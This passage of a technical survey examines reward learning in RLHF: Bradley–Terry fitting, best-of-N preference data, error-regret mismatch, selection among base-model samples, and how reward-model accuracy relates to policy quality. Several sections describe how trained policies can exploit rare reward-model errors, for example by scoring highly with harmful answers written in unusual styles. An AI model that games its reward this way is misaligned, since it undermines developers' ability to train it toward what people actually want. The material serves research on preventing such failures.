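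The lattice results assume that even some sub-exponential algorithms do not exist, but the refutation alone gives no faster attack on lattice problems. The usual translation of an n-dimensional lattice problem into 3-SAT needs on the order of n² variables or more, and a running time of 2^o(n²) can be far longer than the 2^O(n) that known lattice algorithms take. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), OpenAI also checked whether its result broke encryption and was reasonably confident that it did not.

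On November 30, Anthropic published a faster quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, which challenges the hardness results more directly. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* says these are structured problems, including Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The hardness results of Tiegel and of Huang and Juba use general lattices and plain LWE, which lack that structure. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic wrote that three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The weaknesses in other cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December are unrelated to the lattice papers. As of early December 2026, then, all the hardness results still stand.

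These hardness results are about the worst case. Tiegel's proof relies on data containing a pattern that is as hard to find as a short lattice vector, and human preferences are unlikely to contain such a pattern. But developers lose the guarantee they had with noise-free labels, that an efficient program will find the best weights whatever the data.

### What Bradley–Terry training recovers

Developers train on the Bradley–Terry loss whether or not the model fits. Pukdee and colleagues work out the result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For each pair, let p be the true probability that the first option wins and q the probability the model predicts. Apart from a constant that training cannot change, the expected loss is proportional to the average over pairs of

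p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the KL divergence from the model's prediction to the truth. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the closest available Bradley–Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. If the true probabilities fit the model, training recovers them.

If no linear reward fits the labels, the learned reward depends on which pairs the developer collects. In the earlier example, two people with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each supply half the answers. If every pair has Δ = (0.8, −0.2), each option wins half the time, and the loss is lowest when w·Δ = 0, which gives weights (0.2, 0.8). If every pair has Δ = (0.2, −0.8), the same two people's answers give weights (0.8, 0.2).

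Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial preferences that they had altered so that the Bradley–Terry model no longer fit, while the target, the closest reward, stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was about as close to this target as it was with unaltered preferences. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered preferences. More data improved the learned reward but could not make the model fit the altered preferences.

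They also show that if the winning and losing replies to a prompt are generated independently, the Bradley–Terry model describes the comparisons exactly. A reply's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. If a developer creates winners by editing the losers, the two are not independent, and the model may fit the data poorly.

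### Margin and connectivity

Small gaps make pairs easy to misrank for a second reason besides unreliable labels. A learned reward ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the score gap is smaller than the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues use this to bound accuracy from below, for any threshold k, by

share of test pairs with gaps of at least k − (constant × complexity) / (k² × connectivity).

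The complexity term falls as the data grow, and connectivity is the measure of coverage introduced earlier.

One experiment tested the role of the gaps by replacing an artificial reward's scores for 16 options with evenly spaced scores in the same order, which widened the smallest gaps. With few comparisons, learning from the new scores was considerably more accurate, especially on pairs that had been nearly tied. The advantage faded with more data. Because the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, wider gaps also made them more reliable, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the gaps themselves from the effect of more reliable labels.

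In another experiment, they multiplied all rewards by a constant and then chose the losing options to maximise connectivity. Choosing them this way improved accuracy only when the constant was large. When it was small, the answers were so nearly random that better connectivity did not help.

In the earlier comparison of four real datasets, the reward trained on UltraFeedback was more accurate than the one trained on SHP, even though UltraFeedback had lower connectivity. The paper attributes this to UltraFeedback's larger score gaps. A simpler explanation is that the test prompts also came from UltraFeedback.

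### Best-of-N data

Developers can widen the gaps by changing how they build pairs. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N replies to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the developer pairs it with either the worst of the other replies or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model learns from such pairs.

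The mathematics is simplest when the losing reply is a separate random draw. If each reply is individually rare, the learned gap between two replies is about

(N − 1) × log(F/F′),

where F and F′ are the shares of replies that score no higher than each of them. For replies at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the gap is 0.59 at N = 2 and 4.1 at N = 8. The model then gives the better reply a 64% chance of winning in the first case and 98% in the second, although the judge's preferences are the same. The order of the replies is right for every N, but the size of the gaps reflects the sampling procedure.

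When the losing reply comes from the same N candidates, the winner is always better, so the labels are noise-free. The Bradley–Terry loss then has no minimum unless the developer limits the rewards. With a limit, the learned gaps approach those of the simpler case as N grows.

A larger N reduces connectivity. More of the winners come from the very top, so the data contain few comparisons between middling replies. If the loser is the worst of N, then as N grows, nearly all comparisons are between the best possible reply and the worst. Connectivity can fall exponentially with N, while the gaps grow only linearly.

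In a synthetic test, larger values of N did better when there were few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons onwards, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, larger values also helped when comparisons were few, but N = 2 never overtook them.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce. On the real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They say that finding the best reply takes at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15. The 2,048 pairs would then require 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs. A large N therefore saves work only if the judge can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which may be possible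 with images.

Developers can also change which replies the language model produces. The gap between two replies grows faster with N when more of the other replies fall between them in quality. The researchers therefore expected mediocre replies to help on a safety dataset, because they lie between harmful and acceptable ones. With N = 4, sampling more low-scoring replies raised accuracy, and sampling more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. A reward model or existing annotations supplied the preferences in these experiments, so the results do not show how human error would change the best N.

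## Using the learned reward to choose or train

Developers usually want a reward model so they can choose the highest-scoring option or train a policy to produce high-scoring options, not just to predict people's answers to comparisons. Prediction error is an average over pairs like those in the training data, but a search for the highest score may end at an option that was rare in that data.

### A 99% accurate reward that picks the worst option

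Suppose that in 99% of pairs one option is better on both features, and the other 1% are trade-offs. The true weights are again (0.7, 0.3). The weights (0, 1), which reward only brevity, still rank the 99% correctly, so their prediction error is at most 1%.

A developer uses the learned weights (0, 1) to choose among options whose two features sum to 1, so any gain in accuracy means an equal loss of brevity. The learned reward ranks the option (0, 1) first, but that option's true score is 0.3, the lowest in the set. The set also includes the option (1, 0), whose true score is 0.7. The learned weights misrank every pair in this set because each pair trades accuracy against brevity.

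More noise-free comparisons would eventually expose this mistake, but only because the data contain occasional trade-offs. The learner just needs to establish that the weight on accuracy is above 0.5, since any such weight selects (1, 0). If these trade-offs resemble those between options with independent, uniform features, about a quarter of them have a cut between 0.5 and 0.7, and the answer to any one of these rules out every weight below 0.5. About 1,200 comparisons give a 95% chance of including at least one such trade-off.

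Accurate weights protect the choice in a way that accurate predictions do not. The learned reward scores its chosen option at least as high as the truly best one, so the loss in true score satisfies

w*·(φ(best) − φ(chosen)) ≤ ‖w* − ŵ‖ × ‖φ(best) − φ(chosen)‖.

If the two learned weights are within a distance of 0.05 of the true weights, the chosen option is at most 0.07 worse than the best option in whatever set the developer searches.

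### When a low test error limits regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this kind of failure an error-regret mismatch. They study an agent that takes an action a in each situation s, and a reward model R̂ trained on situation–action pairs from a distribution D. Their measure of error is the average difference from the true reward R, as a share of the range between its highest and lowest values:

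E_D[ |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| ] / range(R).

Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The choice of (0, 1) above has regret 1. Fluri and colleagues call D safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every policy that maximises a reward model with error at most ε has regret below L.

Their first theorem is encouraging. If D gives every situation–action pair some positive probability, then for any L above zero there is an error ε small enough to make D safe. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

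ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range(J)/range(R)) × min D(s, a) × L.

Here γ is the discount factor and J is a policy's expected total discounted reward. The condition is tight up to a factor of √2. It is hard to meet because of the term min D(s, a), the probability of the rarest situation–action pair. With a million pairs, this probability is at most one in a million, so a permitted regret of 10% would require an error below about 0.00000007.

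The second theorem fixes ε in advance. D is then unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the situation–action pairs it ever visits have total probability below ε under D. This is because a reward model could give those pairs the highest true reward and equal the true reward everywhere else. Its error would be below ε, since it is wrong only on those pairs, and by no more than the full range of the true reward. The bad policy would be optimal for this model because it collects the highest reward at every step.

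In some problems no data distribution is safe. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no visited pairs in common, the data cannot cover all of them well, because the probabilities of the sets of pairs they visit add up to at most 1. For ε = 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri argues that chatbots may meet this condition because a harmful answer can be written in so many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers rarely occur in training data, so a reward model can score them highly with almost no increase in its average error.

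These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model makes D unsafe even if training would almost never produce it. Fluri calls them weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. The bad model can also be any function, whereas a linear reward cannot raise the score of one rare answer alone, because changing a weight changes the score of every option with that feature. The proof of the second theorem therefore does not apply to linear rewards, although the 99% example shows that they can fail in the same way.

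Fluri and colleagues show that, without regularisation, the safe distributions are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Writing down these inequalities requires knowing the true reward, so developers cannot use them to check their own data.

### What a penalty for leaving the reference policy changes

RLHF's penalty for leaving the reference policy should keep the trained policy near the data. Fluri and colleagues again prove one positive and one negative theorem for training with such a penalty. If D covers every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, though the reference policy may be poor.

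By the negative theorem, D is unsafe if some deterministic policy has the worst possible regret and D gives the pairs it visits a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C). C depends on the penalty, among other things. With a penalty, the bad behaviour must be rarer in the data for the theorem to apply, but D is still unsafe if that behaviour is rare enough.

A version for RLHF uses Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, data sampled from the reference policy and a KL penalty. The data are then unsafe if every prompt has some bad reply that is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy. The formula for the best penalised policy shows why the penalty does not prevent this. If all other replies have equal rewards, a reply with a reference probability of one in a million needs a reward lead of 13.8τ to reach a probability of one half, where τ is the strength of the penalty. For a reply with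 a reference probability of one in a trillion, the lead only has to double to 27.6τ, while the number of training pairs that could reveal the false reward falls by a factor of a million.

Capping the reward makes the penalty more effective. Noise-free labels put no limit on the scale of the learned reward, but non-negative weights that sum to 1 keep every score between 0 and 1. The best penalised policy can then multiply the probability of any reply by at most exp(1/τ). At τ = 0.1 this is about 22,000, so a reply with a reference probability of one in a million still has a probability below 2.3%.

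### From score errors to misranked pairs

Fluri and colleagues measure errors in scores, whereas the halfspace theorem limits the share of misranked pairs. They show that their measure is an upper bound on many common training objectives, so a reward model that is close to the truth by their measure also does well on those objectives. Their negative results therefore carry over, but their positive results do not, because a model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still have badly wrong scores.

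Prediction error needs a separate check because a tiny error in a score can reverse a near-tie. The bad reward model from the second theorem agrees with the true reward except on the options that the bad policy chooses, so it can misrank a pair only if the pair contains one of those options. When both options are drawn independently from D, the probability of such a pair is less than 2ε. A reward model can therefore rank 99% of pairs correctly and still be maximized by a policy with high regret, provided D gives that policy's options a total probability below 0.5%.

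For a single choice among finitely many options, a sufficiently low prediction error guarantees the right choice. If each option has a probability of at least p and there are no ties, every pair makes up at least 2p² of the data, so a learned reward with an error below 2p² misranks no pair. With a million equally likely options, this guarantee requires an error below two in a trillion.

### Choosing among samples from the base model

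A developer can avoid the rarest options by leaving the base model unchanged, sampling several replies from it and choosing one. If the model gives a bad reply with probability one in a million, the chance that this reply appears among 19 samples is at most 19 in a million, however highly the reward model scores it.

Hanneke and colleagues turn this idea into a learning guarantee. They assume that every reply is either good or bad and that the true reward belongs to a known class, so the labels are realisable. They also assume that, for almost every prompt, the base model gives a good reply with probability at least g. The learner trains on prompts that each have k sampled replies, with each reply labelled good or bad. For a new prompt, it receives k fresh replies from the same model and must select a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

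Half of the permitted error ε covers the chance that all k replies are bad, which requires k to be at least (1/g) × ln(2/ε). If one reply in five is good (g = 0.2) and ε is 5%, k must be at least 19. The other half covers mistakes in choosing among the k replies. The learner uses the training data to build a comparator that predicts which of two replies is good when exactly one is. It then compares every pair of replies and selects the reply with the most wins.

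Suppose a tournament compares every pair of replies from a set of G good and B bad ones, and the comparator always picks the good reply when it compares a good one with a bad one. Every good reply then wins at least B times, while a bad reply can beat only other bad replies and so wins at most B − 1 times. The reply with the most wins must therefore be good. This holds whatever the comparator does with two good or two bad replies, even if its choices among them form cycles.

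Nineteen replies form 171 pairs, so the comparator must err on no more than about 0.015% of pairs for the total to stay within 2.5%. The proof can add up the error rates over pairs because each pair of fresh replies has the same distribution as the training pairs. If the developer first trained the base model to score well and then sampled from the result, the pairs would come from a different distribution and the comparator's error bound would no longer apply.

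#### The alignment dimension

The number of training prompts needed depends on what Hanneke and colleagues call the alignment dimension. A class of rewards shatters a set of d triples, each containing a prompt and two replies, if for every way of choosing one winner per triple, some reward in the class labels all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d triples. It is a VC dimension that counts only pairs of one good and one bad reply. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

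Choosing a good reply can be far easier than telling which replies are good. In one of their examples, each prompt has two possible replies. The first is always good. The second may be good or bad, and its quality on one prompt doesn't help predict its quality on another, so the VC dimension is infinite. The alignment dimension, however, is zero, and the learner needs no training data. It picks the first reply if that is among the samples. Otherwise it picks the second, which must be good if any sample is. A learner that first fits a good-or-bad reward to the data may label both replies good on a new prompt and pick the second when it is bad.

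Every method that learns a good-or-bad reward in advance and then chooses by it fails on another example. Replies are numbered, and on each prompt those up to some unknown threshold are good. The base model produces only the last good reply and the first bad one, so learning a reward from other prompts does not reveal a new prompt's threshold. But choosing the lowest-numbered sample is always safe, and a reward with more than two values can make that choice by scoring lower numbers higher. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether such rewards are always enough.

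Suppose the reward is linear and a reply is good when its score w*·φ exceeds some threshold, which may differ from prompt to prompt. In every pair of one good and one bad reply, the good one has the higher score, so whenever this class shatters a set of pairs, halfspaces through the origin shatter the corresponding difference vectors. The alignment dimension is therefore at most m, the number of features, even if the thresholds are completely unpredictable. With a linear comparator, the tournament winner is the reply with the highest score.

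#### Noise-free comparisons instead of good-or-bad labels

Hanneke and colleagues also leave open the general case in which true rewards take many values and the labels are pairwise preferences. The aim there is to produce a reply that beats a fresh one from the base model with probability 1 − ε. For linear rewards and noise-free labels, a short argument gives a bound. Let the learned reward choose the best of k replies, and then draw one more from the same model. If the extra reply is truly better than the chosen one, either the learned reward also ranks it above all k, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1), or the learned reward misranks it against at least one of them, which happens with probability at most k × e₁. Without ties, the chosen reply therefore loses with probability at most

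1/(k + 1) + k × e₁.

This is 5% when k = 39 and the prediction error is 0.064%. The earlier bound for maximum-margin weights implies that, with six features, about 9,400 noise-free comparisons are enough to achieve that prediction error on average.

When the learned reward is imperfect, sampling more replies eventually weakens the bound, although the actual results may still improve. At a prediction error of 1%, the bound is lowest at k = 9, where the chosen reply loses at most 19% of the time.

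### Reward-model accuracy and the trained policy

Most experiments on this question train all the layers of the reward model and use another, usually larger, model to judge true quality. They therefore test the general link between accuracy and policy quality more than they test linear rewards.

A reward model's accuracy is a good predictor of how well it chooses among samples. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark of picking the correct reply out of four. They then used each model to choose the best of 16 replies from a fixed language model on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark scores and task results was 0.87.

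The link was much weaker when they trained a policy instead. They used 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or had different training prompts, even if the reward model was among the highest scoring. We would expect this pattern from the theory, though 17 reward models are far fewer than 113.

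In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Even when they measured the reward models' accuracy on the training prompts, its correlation with improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A modified accuracy measure usually predicted this improvement better. It ignores a ranking mistake if the worse replies still score below the policy's average, since training will not favour them.

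#### Rare errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict Fluri and colleagues. If a reward model is wrong only about replies that the initial policy rarely gives, policy gradient training on it leads to nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. Policy gradient changes a reply's probability in proportion to how likely the reply already is, so rare replies have little influence at first.

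The two results differ because Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy reaches the optimum, while Shang and colleagues stop training after a fixed time T. Stopping early gives some protection, but the proven protection weakens quickly as T grows, because the allowed probability of the misjudged replies shrinks like exp(−10B²T), where B is the greatest length of a feature vector. If B = 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the policies may differ by at most 1% in total variation distance, the misjudged replies may have a total probability of about 5 in 10 million at T = 1 and about 2 in 100 billion at T = 2.

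An error in the learned reward can even help training. If the model being trained is much more likely to give a mediocre reply than the best one, training on the true reward may first raise the mediocre reply's probability and then stall. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre reply a very low score avoids this.

The researchers tested a related effect by training a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave one point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with the half-point reward, but it learned both with the stricter reward. The half-point reward is a linear reward with weights (0.5, 0.5) on two yes-or-no features. It never ranks a reply that fails a constraint above one that satisfies both, so misranking such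 pairs does not explain why the model sometimes learned only one constraint.

#### More accurate judges with worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found cases where the more accurate reward model trained the worse policy. Their reward models were language models that judged short stories, and a larger judge supplied the reference labels. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered immediately. But when each judge compared new stories from a policy in training, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

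The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge, like the quick judges, answered immediately, and it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the story from the quick judges' policies in 42 of them, close to an even split.

The same experiments suggest that better judges help. Training a quick judge on the reference labels made it much more accurate and raised the peak rating of the policy trained with it from 476 to 961. Larger judges also usually produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports better chat results from larger reward models, but a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better policy. Its smallest reward model, with seven billion parameters, tended to reward longer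 replies.

A reward model's average accuracy can hide the errors that training will exploit. The conference slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) report that, in a synthetic setting, reward models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how far a policy over-optimises them. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot training in which the success rate rose while one specific kind of failure became more common. The reward model's overall accuracy hid its errors on those cases.

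#### Keeping the reward accurate as the policy changes

A reward model can stay accurate while a policy is trained on it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated it on answers from four language models, then kept it fixed while they trained a fifth. Over 100 training steps, its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy had learned to exploit it. The policy's improvement was limited because 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training were all right or all wrong, and even a good reward gives almost no signal in those groups. A hundred steps is a short run, and longer training might still have exposed weaknesses in the judge.

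If accuracy falls, a developer can refit the reward model to the policy's current behaviour. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) do this without new labels in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They weight each old comparison by the probability of its two replies under the current policy, divided by their probability under the original one. Comparisons whose replies have become more likely therefore count for more.

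They assume that no reward model in the class matches human preferences exactly, so the best fit depends on which replies the data emphasise. If the true reward were linear in the known features and the data covered every direction, unlimited data would give the same weights under either policy, and reweighting would be unnecessary.

On a summarisation task with a small language model, the full method raised the share of summaries that a larger reward model scored above the reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. The method combines reweighting with a KL penalty measured from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%, so the penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised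 the weights to the power 0.001 to reduce their variance, which turns a ratio of one million into about 1.014.
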